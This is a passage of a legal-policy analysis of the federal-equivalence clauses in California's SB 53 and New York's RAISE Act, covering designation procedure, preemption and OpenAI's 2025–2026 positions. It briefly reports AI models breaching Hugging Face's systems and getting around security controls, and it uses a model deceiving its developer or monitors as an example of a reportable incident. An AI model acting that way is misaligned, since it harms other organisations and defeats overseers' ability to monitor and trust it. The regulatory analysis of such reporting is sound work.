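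At the committee's hearing on September 11, Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the latest amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode had given the news site a similar account. By these accounts, the governor's office helped shape the amendments that contained the clause. It had also received OpenAI's letter, so some influence is plausible. But neither Wiener nor Billen mentioned OpenAI at the hearing or discussed where the clause came from.

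A clause that deferred to an adequate federal reporting standard would also have suited industry lobbyists, Anthropic, and Wiener. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that lobbyists were complaining, mostly in Wiener's office, about a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, supported SB 53 but said it would ideally prefer federal rules. Wiener told the hearing that in an ideal world a single federal regulation would apply everywhere, though he did not expect Congress to pass one.

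OpenAI does not appear in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken positions, Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 29 to 8. The clause had first appeared only eight days before final passage, which may be why lawmakers left so little explanation of it.

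### OpenAI's position in 2026

By the following summer, OpenAI was supporting the kind of state law that the proposal in its letter would have let it avoid. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes an approach the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states would pass laws that mirror one another and together form a de facto national standard until Congress enacted a real one. Lehane praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois and named three elements that states should share: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits.

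In this July 2026 statement, Lehane no longer asked states to treat a CAISI agreement as compliance with their laws, and he did not mention the EU code. He still wanted CAISI to be central to federal testing and argued that states should leave national-security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. He was now using the argument about expertise to divide the work between state and federal governments. This version is more persuasive because a state can leave the testing of weapons risks to CAISI while keeping its own rules on incident reports.

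OpenAI went further on August 21, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security controls. The company wrote, "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place."

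Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presented the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. OpenAI has changed its position, but it still has an interest in consistent rules. A large company can accept a demanding rule more easily if every state has the same one and its competitors must follow it too. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called OpenAI's post a good clarification but disliked the company's "obsession with constantly repeating the idea of reverse federalism", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

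OpenAI's new proposals could also make the equivalence clause harder to use. The clause covers only incident reporting, so a company following a designated federal standard would still have to meet a new duty to monitor its models. If California also required developers to report the conduct they found, a federal standard would need a comparable requirement to remain substantially equivalent. If the standard lacked one, Cal OES would have to revoke its designation.

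In September OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and said it would support state legislation until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It endorsed four California bills the same day. One would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to guard against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Such a bill would turn a federal standard into a state obligation. This is nearly the opposite of how the 2025 letter proposed to use federal expertise, which was to have California excuse companies from state obligations because they were working with a federal agency.

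## The case for a state-controlled route and the case for one national law

Many people on both sides of the debate over state AI laws want a national safety standard. Newsom called for one when he signed SB 53. The Hill reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the law while calling federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". The dispute is largely over who should decide whether a federal standard is good enough to replace the states' rules. The equivalence clauses leave that decision to an agency in each state, while the main alternative would have Congress decide once for the whole country, whether or not the states agreed.

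### Acting first and deferring later

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) told the state Senate that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California would need to align its rules with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He wrote that SB 53 met this obligation by creating a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting.

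The case for such a pathway is strong. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a large federal bill (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). Congress had not set a safety standard or stopped the states from setting their own. Waiting would have left a state without incident reports in the meantime, but legislating risked leaving companies with two sets of rules later. The equivalence clause reduces that risk because, once a suitable federal rule exists, Cal OES can accept it by regulation without lawmakers having to reopen and renegotiate the statute.

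But SB 53 lets companies follow federal rules in place of its own only for incident reporting. For everything else, Newsom's message asked the legislature to watch federal developments and align state law with them, while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". Even if Congress adopted an excellent rule on safety frameworks, California would need a new statute before a company could follow the federal rule instead. Newsom offered alignment only with federal standards at least as protective as California's, and did not say what the state should do about weaker ones.

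California chose that limit, and the method does not require it. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that its clause also covers safety frameworks and independent audits. California could widen its clause in the same way.

Governor Hochul made a different argument for state action when she signed the RAISE Act. She said it built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). On this view, large states can supply much of the uniformity that Congress has not. Dunne thinks this approach could work because many frontier companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. The business group Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step toward reducing the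 patchwork "in the absence of federal action".

Hochul was talking about agreement between states, so her statement supports the equivalence clauses only indirectly. The more alike the two states' duties are, the more likely it is that one federal text can satisfy both. But the two states never had the same reporting deadline. California's 15-day limit was already law when Hochul approved the RAISE Act, and her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, listed the 72-hour limit among the changes she had agreed with the legislature.

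OpenAI also saw SB 53 as a way to bring state and federal rules together. On the day Newsom signed it, seven weeks after Lehane's letter, a company spokesperson said that "if implemented correctly", the law was "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### Would the clauses protect state law in court?

In September 2026, Morrison Foerster suggested that the clauses may act as a "safety valve", making courts less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state regimes. Implied preemption often depends on conflict between state and federal rules, and there is less conflict if a company can satisfy the state by following the federal rule. The firm limits this argument to cases in which Congress has not expressly preempted state law.

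Suppose Congress required developers to report AI incidents to a federal agency without mentioning state law. Suppose a company then sued California and New York, arguing that the federal law implicitly displaces their reporting duties.

The company might claim that it cannot obey both sets of rules. Different deadlines would not prove this, because it could meet the earliest one. It would have a better claim if federal law prohibited it from giving states the details of an incident, perhaps because those details were classified. In California, the equivalence clause could solve that problem once the company was on the federal route. In New York, the conflict would return because the company would have to send the state copies of its federal reports.

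California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A testing agreement might qualify if it were a binding contract and prohibited certain disclosures. Unlike the equivalence clause, this exception requires no designation and no equivalent federal standard.

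The company might argue instead that the state duties obstruct Congress's goals. The equivalence clauses are most useful to the state against this argument. If Congress wanted companies to report quickly through one federal channel, and the state had agreed to accept compliance through that channel, the state's lawyers could reply that the company only had to file a declaration to avoid the duplicate duty.

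The reply fails if Congress deliberately chose a lighter rule. Suppose it gave companies 30 days to report because it thought shorter deadlines wasteful. Neither state could designate that rule, since 30 days is plainly weaker than 15 days or 72 hours. The state duties would still apply, so the clauses would give companies no relief when federal and state policy conflicted most. The clauses help mainly when the federal rule is about as strict as the state's, and the remaining conflict is then largely duplicate paperwork, which is a weak ground for preemption.

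Even if a strict federal rule exists, the argument is weak until the state agency designates that rule. A court would probably give little weight to a compliance route that the state could have opened but had not. The clause might show that the legislature wanted to cooperate, but without a designation it would not reduce the company's burden.

The clauses may not help if Congress means to occupy the whole field of AI incident reporting, because even a state rule identical to the federal one must then give way. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a state offense to break federal registration rules for immigrants, although Arizona had added no registration rule of its own. The equivalence clauses similarly make a developer's breach of a designated federal standard a violation of state law. Courts might be slower to find an occupied field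 here than in immigration, since states have long legislated on public safety. But if they did find one, the states could not enforce the federal standard, even though they had accepted it.

The clauses also cannot defeat an express preemption provision. If Congress validly forbids a state law, the state cannot save it by making compliance more convenient. If Congress removes the state reporting duty, the equivalence clause has no duty left to satisfy. Drafts in both houses in 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate version. The House draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

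The clauses could matter more before Congress votes than in a later lawsuit. Morrison Foerster suggests that they may inform the debate over whether a federal law should include express preemption. A member of Congress who favors a strict federal standard might see less need to override states that have already offered to accept one. A member who favors a light standard would have more reason to override them, because the states have also made clear which federal rules they will not accept.

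### The case that only Congress can end the patchwork

President Trump argued for a single national law in an executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups, and that some states impermissibly regulate beyond their borders. He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

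Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had applied the argument to frontier AI that September. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he urged Congress to expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and laboratories. He wanted CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to oversee the models' safety, with more authority and money if necessary.

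Thierer's central point concerns representation as well as cost. A company that offers one model nationwide tends to follow the rules of the strictest large state. People in other states then live under rules made by legislators they did not elect, and a state that prefers lighter regulation cannot really try it. Dunne describes nearly the same mechanism, but as a way for California, New York and Illinois to shape national policy, and the two disagree about whether that is good.

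Hochul herself worried about the patchwork of state rules three months before she signed the RAISE Act. Thierer quotes her saying in September 2025 that "it's hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does". California accepted a version of this argument within its own borders. SB 53 displaces any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so cities cannot decide for themselves whether the state's standard is good enough to replace their own.

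In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer conclude that "a preemptive national standard is essential" to stop contradictory state mandates. Most of their evidence concerns other kinds of law. They cite a forecast that Colorado's law on AI discrimination would lead to the loss of more than 30,000 jobs, and legal fees of $6,000 or more for an average start-up that changes its privacy policy. Neither figure is much help in estimating the cost of reporting a critical safety incident, and a company that trains models with more than 10^26 operations is very different from the average start-up.

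The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that companies might face "a medley of compliance burdens". But it compared SB 53 with New York's original bill, and several of the differences it listed have since disappeared or shrunk. The original bill set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's threshold of more than 50 people and caps those fines at $3 million. The deadlines for reporting safety incidents still differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

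None of these three works discusses the clauses, but their arguments suggest several objections. One is that a company has no right to the federal route. If Congress adopted a national standard and Cal OES declined to designate it, the company would owe both a federal and a California report, which is the duplication that a national standard is supposed to end.

A second objection follows from Thierer's point about large states. A federal rule can work under both clauses only if its deadline is about as strict as New York's, so New York has considerable influence over what the rule must contain before companies can use it in place of both state duties. If another state adopted a 48-hour deadline with a similar clause, a federal rule would need an even stricter deadline before companies could use it in place of every state's duty.

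The number of decisions would grow too. A company that needs two designations and must file two declarations under two states' laws would need twenty of each under twenty states' laws, and any of the twenty agencies could later revoke its designation. Congress could replace these designations and declarations with a one-sentence provision.

These objections are sound, but how much they matter in practice depends on the cost of duplicate reporting. The reports are short, and the events that trigger them should be rare. Sending a second report is much easier than building a model to satisfy two conflicting design rules, and a company that can investigate a serious AI incident can manage it. The cost argument for a single national law is therefore much stronger for state AI regulation as a whole than for the duties covered by these clauses, though the argument about who should decide remains.

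Thierer also argues, much as Lehane did, that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. The argument has limited force when applied to designation, because an official can compare a ten-day limit with a 72-hour one without a security clearance. But comparing two definitions of a reportable incident could require more technical skill, and any state agency would struggle to assess a federal standard with classified parts.

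### What the executive order means for the clauses

An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Trump directed federal officials to use other means, including challenging state AI laws in court and limiting some broadband funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

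Much of the order concerns state laws that might make models alter truthful answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed this part in a proposed policy statement on undisclosed changes to models' outputs, described in PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). That proposal has little to do with the equivalence clauses, because incident reporting does not require a company to change a model's answers.

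Another part of the order is much closer to these clauses. Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. The deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department identified onerous state laws. A standard adopted that way would be a federal regulation, one of the kinds of text a state can designate.

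If such a standard validly preempted the states' reporting duties, companies would not need the equivalence clauses. If the duties remained in force, perhaps because a court found that the FCC lacked the authority to displace them, Cal OES and the New York office could consider designating the standard. But they might well find that it did not qualify, because a "minimally burdensome" rule could be weaker than the state duties and a general disclosure rule might not be intended to address catastrophic risk. The order could therefore produce a federal reporting standard that companies could not use to meet their state duties.

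Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine expected that the federal government might use this compelled-speech argument against the RAISE Act. The equivalence clause would be a poor defense because it has no effect before designation, and afterwards New York would still require a copy of each federal report. The states could better respond that incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public-records laws. The compelled-speech argument is probably stronger against the duty to publish safety frameworks, which the clauses do not cover.

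The order's legislative plan does not exempt frontier safety laws either. Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data-center matters or states' own use of AI. He left room for other exceptions but did not name catastrophic risk as one.

### The fear of a weak national rule

Some safety advocates want stronger federal law but fear that Congress will copy a weak state law and prevent the states from improving on it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this case in its November 2025 paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called SB 53 a good first step toward transparency but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework".

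Its first criticism is that SB 53 leaves too much to companies. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. A company could publish a framework that in effect commits it to almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. The law doesn't require an outside auditor to check whether the company follows its framework. It also doesn't require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk.

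The group's other main concern is that a national law would be slow to update. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can update SB 53 fairly easily, while Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree that it needs changing. A national law that simply copied SB 53 could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up". To avoid this, the group wanted a federal agency to have the power to change which models and developers the law covers and which incidents developers must report.

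The worry became more pressing when Hochul and New York lawmakers agreed to rewrite the RAISE bill along the lines of SB 53, weeks after the group had pointed to the original bill as a stronger alternative. Hochul's "unified benchmark" was therefore based on a law the group considered unfit to be a national standard. Illinois has since added independent audits, so Congress now has a stronger state model it could copy.

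The equivalence clauses offer some protection against the result the group feared, because a materially weaker federal reporting rule cannot qualify to replace a state's own. A state can also strengthen its reporting duty and stop relying on a federal rule that is no longer strong enough, though express preemption could prevent it from doing so.

But the clauses compare a federal rule only with the state's existing duty, which may be too narrow. If Congress copied California's four kinds of reportable incident, Cal OES could accept the result even though a company would still not have to report a theft of model weights that caused no harm. And if Congress combined weak rules with express preemption, the clauses would provide no protection. Safety groups have most reason to fear that combination. When the House draft appeared in June 2026, a safety group complained that it did too little about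 the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The facts in dispute

People who trust Congress more may never agree with people who trust state agencies more about which should have the final word. Much of the rest of their disagreement depends on how the clauses work in practice.

| Question | What would favor the state-controlled route | What would favor one national law |
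|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a federal standard is equivalent? | Agencies apply the statutory test promptly and explain their decisions | Agencies delay or refuse for political reasons, and companies have no effective remedy |
| What could qualify? | Federal officials issue reporting rules or guidance about as strict as the states' | Federal rules are too light or serve a different purpose |
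| What does the state still learn? | State officials hear of serious incidents in time to act | Reports stay in Washington, so state control adds little protection |
| Would the states judge alike? | California and New York designate the same text and keep it designated | One state accepts a text that the other rejects, so companies still face two systems |

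## Who decides that a federal standard is equivalent

Cal OES decides whether a federal standard is equivalent for California, and the New York office decides for New York. A developer cannot certify its own federal reporting as equivalent, and a federal agency cannot decide the question by declaring that its rule matches state law. Courts become involved only if someone challenges the state agency's action or failure to act.

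The attorneys general enforce both acts, but they do not decide on equivalence either. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general more of the reporting system, including the yearly summary of incidents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, the bill had assigned the system to the emergency office. As a result, the attorney general sues over a missing report but does not decide whether a federal report could replace it.

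### The power to refuse

Each agency "may" designate a federal text. California's equivalence clause is in its Business and Professions Code, and section 19 of that code defines "may" as permissive and "shall" as mandatory. The section of SB 53 that contains the clause, as CounselStack reproduces it, uses "shall" for Cal OES's duties to review developers' reports and to revoke a designation that no longer qualifies. New York's clause has the same contrast between "may" and "shall".

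Even if Congress passed a law with a 24-hour deadline and a longer list of incidents than either state's, neither agency would have to designate it. Illinois, by contrast, made designation mandatory.

An agency might have good reasons not to accept a federal standard as equivalent. Cal OES would stop receiving reports directly, and it might want to see whether a new federal office enforces its deadline before relying on that office. But neither clause lists acceptable reasons for declining or requires the agency to give any. Neither clause creates an application procedure either, although Davis Polk describes the New York office's job as approving federal laws or guidance as alternative standards, which may suggest that somebody applies for approval.

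An agency may decline to designate a federal text that meets every condition, but it cannot designate one that fails any of them, even to spare companies paperwork.

### From proposal to regulation

Because a designation is a regulation, each agency has to follow its state's general rulemaking statute. Neither equivalence clause provides an exemption or a faster procedure.

| Step | California (Government Code) | New York (State Administrative Procedure Act) |
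|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Cal OES publishes a notice, the proposed text and its reasons (sections 11346.2 to 11346.5) | The office publishes a notice in the State Register and prepares an impact statement (sections 202 and 202-a) |
| Public comment | At least 45 days, with a hearing if someone requests one in time (sections 11346.4 and 11346.8) | At least 60 days (section 202) |
| Response to comments | Cal OES answers each objection and recommendation (section 11346.9) | The office publishes an assessment of the comments (section 202) |
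| Outside review | The Office of Administrative Law has 30 working days to approve or reject the regulation (sections 11349.1 and 11349.3) | A legislative commission can examine and criticize the rule but cannot veto it (Legislative Law, section 87) |
| Start date | Normally one of four quarterly dates (section 11343.4) | Publication of the notice of adoption, or a later date the office chooses (section 203) |

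Suppose Cal OES published a proposal on March 5, 2027. The comment period would end on April 19 at the earliest. If Cal OES needed six weeks to answer the comments and submitted the regulation on June 1, the Office of Administrative Law would have until mid-July to review it. The designation would then normally take effect on October 1, almost seven months after the proposal. New York could finish in perhaps three or four months because its process has no comparable legal review or quarterly calendar.

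The Office of Administrative Law is a separate state agency that checks, among other things, whether a regulation is clear, necessary and within the authority of the agency that issued it. It could reject a designation that left developers unsure which federal provisions they had to follow, but it would not decide whether relying on a federal standard was good policy.

A developer can formally ask for a designation in California. Under sections 11340.6 and 11340.7 of the Government Code, any interested person may petition an agency to adopt a regulation, and the agency has 30 days to deny the petition in writing, with reasons, or schedule a public hearing. Cal OES would therefore at least have to explain a refusal. New York's statute appears to have no general petition procedure, though section 204 lets people ask how an existing statute or rule applies to them. A developer could still write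 to the New York office, but the office would have no deadline to reply.

New York's office has more freedom than Cal OES to explain in advance how it will approach equivalence. It could use its general rulemaking power to adopt criteria for equivalence, or a form for declarations of intent, before any federal standard exists. It could also publish purely explanatory guidance without a formal rulemaking, because section 102 of the state's procedure act does not count such guidance as a rule. In California, section 11340.5 of the Government Code bars agencies from using general guidelines that amount to regulations unless they adopt them as regulations, and SB 53 expressly authorizes Cal OES only to designate particular federal texts.

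### When the federal text changes

A federal agency could amend a rule soon after a state designated that rule as equivalent. Whether the amendment would count under state law depends on how a state regulation may refer to an outside document.

Section 20 of Title 1 of the California Code of Regulations requires a regulation that incorporates a document by reference to identify the document by title and date. The regulation may omit the date only if a statute or other law requires the state to adopt later amendments too, and SB 53 has no such requirement. The California Supreme Court applied a similar principle to statutes in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), holding that a specific reference to another enactment normally adopts it as it stood when the reference was made.

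A developer that breaches a federal text designated by Cal OES violates state law, so the text in effect becomes a state rule for that developer. Cal OES could argue that a designation only names the text and does not incorporate it, but the Office of Administrative Law would probably still insist on a date for the text.

New York law suggests the same conclusion, though less explicitly. Under Article IV, section 8 of the state constitution, a rule takes effect only after the agency files it with the Department of State. The New York office's filing would not include later federal amendments. New York agencies often address this by citing the Code of Federal Regulations as revised on a stated date. If the office instead designated a federal rule "as amended from time to time", a challenger could argue that federal officials were changing New York's rules without the required filing.

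A dated designation protects the states if the federal agency later relaxes its deadline, because developers on the federal route must still meet the deadline in the designated version. A change in procedure could cause more trouble, because developers might be unable to comply with the designated version if the agency closed the portal named in it.

A dated reference also complicates the duty to revoke, because a company could argue that the designated version has not changed and so still meets the conditions for designation. This argument is weak for a law or regulation, because a version no longer in force does not "impose" anything. It is stronger for guidance, since an old guide still "states" its standards after the federal agency has replaced it. The better reading is that the state agency must look at the current federal text, because otherwise a dated designation would almost never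 trigger the duty to revoke.

Revoking a designation is also a rulemaking, so an agency that is required to revoke one may still need months to do it. Both states have emergency procedures. California's requires five working days' notice in most cases and gives the Office of Administrative Law ten days for review, while a New York emergency rule can take effect as soon as the agency files it. To use these procedures, each agency would have to show an urgent threat to public safety or welfare, and the extension of a federal deadline from 72 hours to four days might not meet that standard.

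A change in state law can also end equivalence, and California's law may change soon. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control. The recommendations, released on November 18, propose to "expand safety incident reporting", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. If the legislature widened the definition, a federal rule that matched today's SB 53 might no longer qualify as equivalent.

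In New York, reporting requirements that the office adds by rule would probably not make it harder for a federal standard to be designated, because the test in the New York State Senate's text covers only subdivision 3. Deemed compliance is also limited to subdivision 3, so a developer that relies on a federal standard might still have to meet the added requirements.

### What the agency has to compare

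The clauses do not list criteria for "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than." An agency applying that phrase would have to compare at least five features of the federal and state rules.

| Feature | State rule | A federal difference that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | The same four kinds in both states | The federal rule covers only incidents that hurt someone, so it omits a model that deceives its developer |
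| Start of the reporting period | California: discovery. New York: a determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | The period starts only when the company formally confirms the incident |
| Deadline | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours for imminent danger to life | The federal rule has no emergency deadline |
| Contents of the report | Both: date, reasons, short description and any link to internal use, though New York's test does not refer to this list | The federal form does not ask about internal use |
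| Developers bound | All frontier developers | The federal rule binds only companies with more than $500 million in revenue |

The last of these differences should matter least. If a federal rule binds only large companies, small ones still owe reports to the state unless they choose to follow the federal standard, so no incident goes unreported because of the difference. A gap in the federal list of incidents is much more serious, because a developer that follows the federal standard might not have to report the missing kind to any government.

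An agency may also have to interpret its own state's law before it can judge the federal one. SB 53's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the law doesn't define "discovering." Cal OES must decide whether that means suspicion, sufficient evidence or confirmation before it can determine whether a federal period that begins at "reasonable belief" starts earlier.

The emergency rule raises a similar problem. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley also reads New York's version as an addition to the ordinary deadline. If that reading is correct, a federal rule would need to require both an emergency disclosure and an ordinary report to match New York's. A federal rule that required one report within 48 hours would be stricter than the ordinary deadline but too slow for the emergency one.

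### Stricter on one point, looser on another

A federal rule could require reports within 24 hours but cover only incidents that caused death or injury. Its deadline would be much shorter than either state's ordinary one, but it would leave out incidents in which a model deceived its developer and no one was hurt. The clauses do not specify whether a shorter deadline can make up for narrower coverage.

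One approach is to judge the federal rule as a whole. The word "substantially" supports this, because it allows some differences and makes substance the test. Another approach is to require each part of the federal rule to match or exceed its state counterpart. The plural wording of the clauses fits this approach, since they compare federal "standards or requirements" with "those required" by the state. But applied strictly, this approach would disqualify a federal rule over a trivial difference in a form, leaving "substantially" with little meaning.

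The most workable approach is probably to let one feature offset another only when both serve the same purpose. The 24-hour rule above should not count as equivalent, because a fast deadline doesn't help when nobody has to report the incident. A deadline's starting point and length can offset each other, because together they determine when the government hears of an incident.

A federal rule might give developers five days to report an incident from when they first suspect it. New York gives them three days from when they have enough facts for a reasonable belief that it occurred. If a company takes exactly two days to get from suspicion to reasonable belief, both reports are due at the same time. If it takes a week, the federal report is due five days before New York's. If the evidence is conclusive at once, the federal report is due two days after New York's.

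Whether that rule is stricter therefore depends on how incidents are usually discovered. If most begin with ambiguous log entries and a long investigation, the federal rule is stricter in most cases. But it is slower for obvious incidents, which may be the most dangerous. Two competent agencies could therefore disagree about whether the federal rule is stricter.

### What a court could review

A company that wanted a designation and could not get one would have a weak case in court. It could seek a writ of mandate under section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure in California, or bring an Article 78 proceeding in New York. In either state, a court can order officials to perform a legal duty and can correct an arbitrary decision, but it normally cannot tell them how to use discretion that the legislature gave them. If Cal OES refused because it wrongly believed that it could not designate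 voluntary guidance, a court might order it to reconsider, but Cal OES could then refuse again for a valid reason.

Opponents of a designation would have more legal options. Under section 11350 of California's Government Code, any interested person can ask a court to declare a regulation invalid. A safety group might argue that the federal text omitted a whole class of incidents and that Cal OES therefore had no power to designate it. The court would probably respect the agency's technical findings, but judges ultimately decide what "substantially equivalent" means. In New York, the group would first have to show standing, which usually requires an injury different from the general public's. That could be hard if its complaint was that state officials would learn less about AI incidents. The RAISE Act's bar on private lawsuits should not block such a suit, because it concerns developers'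 violations of the act, not challenges to the office's rules.

The duty to revoke is easier to enforce than the power to designate, at least in simple cases. If Congress repealed the designated law, a court could order the agency to revoke the designation. But if a federal agency had only narrowed one definition, deciding whether the rule was still substantially equivalent would require judgment, and New York courts are reluctant to compel acts that do.

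A developer could not raise equivalence for the first time as a defense. Suppose an attorney general sued a developer that had reported an incident only to a federal agency, under a strict federal rule that neither state had designated. The judge could not designate the rule, but the federal report might still help reduce the penalty, since New York bases the amount on the severity of the violation.

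### An emergency agency and a financial regulator

Cal OES's staff respond to disasters, so they should be good at judging whether a federal deadline would give police, hospitals or network defenders enough time to act. Writing rules for private companies is a smaller part of the agency's work.

New York's Department of Financial Services routinely deals with disputes over when a reporting deadline starts, the kind an equivalence decision would involve. Its cybersecurity rule for financial companies, section 500.17 of Title 23 of the state's regulations, has a 72-hour reporting deadline that runs from the company's determination that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar position in AI. The AI office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, has related experience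 as a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, Spangler reports.

Neither background is ideal for deciding whether two definitions of a deceptive model cover the same behavior. Cal OES has begun to acquire some of the needed knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, lists a co-author, Michael Chen, who now works at the agency. One hire is weak evidence of an agency's abilities, but Cal OES can also consult outsiders, as the state did when four academic and technology experts advised on the November recommendations.

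Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If the California and New York agencies shared reports, they could judge a federal standard partly by the incidents disclosed under it, as well as by its wording.

Based on the statutes' text alone, New York's regulator looks better prepared to compare a federal standard with the state's requirements. Cal OES is probably the better judge of how much harm a late report would cause in an emergency.

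### Work on the clauses by December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have publicly proposed a designation or issued guidance on applying the equivalence test. The Cal OES page for developers does not mention federal standards. Newsom's September order gave state agencies deadlines for certifying independent verification organizations, registering AI auditors and recommending changes to the law, but it did not tell Cal OES to designate a federal text or prepare criteria for doing so.

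New York has concentrated on getting its office running and, as EconoTimes reported, on registering large developers before the act takes effect.

Even if both agencies published proposals in the first week of January, New York's 60-day comment period would delay a designation until March at the earliest. Under California's usual calendar, a designation proposed that week would probably take effect on July 1.

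## What happens while no federal standard exists

Each state's equivalence clause has no effect until a state agency designates a federal standard. Until then, developers must meet California's 15-day reporting deadline and, from January 1, 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither act suspends its reporting duty while Congress or a federal agency works on a standard. A developer that filed a declaration of intent today would gain nothing, because it would have no designated standard to follow.

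A developer also gains no legal protection by voluntarily following federal guidance, and a state attorney general could use a federal report as evidence against it. If a company told a federal agency at noon on January 11, 2027 that a model had deceived its monitors in a reportable way, it could hardly deny that it knew of the incident by then. Its reports would be due to New York by noon on January 14 and to California by January 26, or sooner if it had learned of the incident earlier. A company that sent only the federal report would violate both acts, even if that report was prompt and thorough.

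### The federal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or regulation in force sets an incident-reporting standard for frontier AI developers. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One measure would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

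The Trump administration moved faster than Congress, mostly through voluntary arrangements. In early June, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The reviews take place before a model's release and do not establish what a developer must report when something goes wrong. In September, the administration reached a further agreement with the industry, covered in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, identifies it as the Accord on Super Intelligence and says it involves six frontier developers. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.

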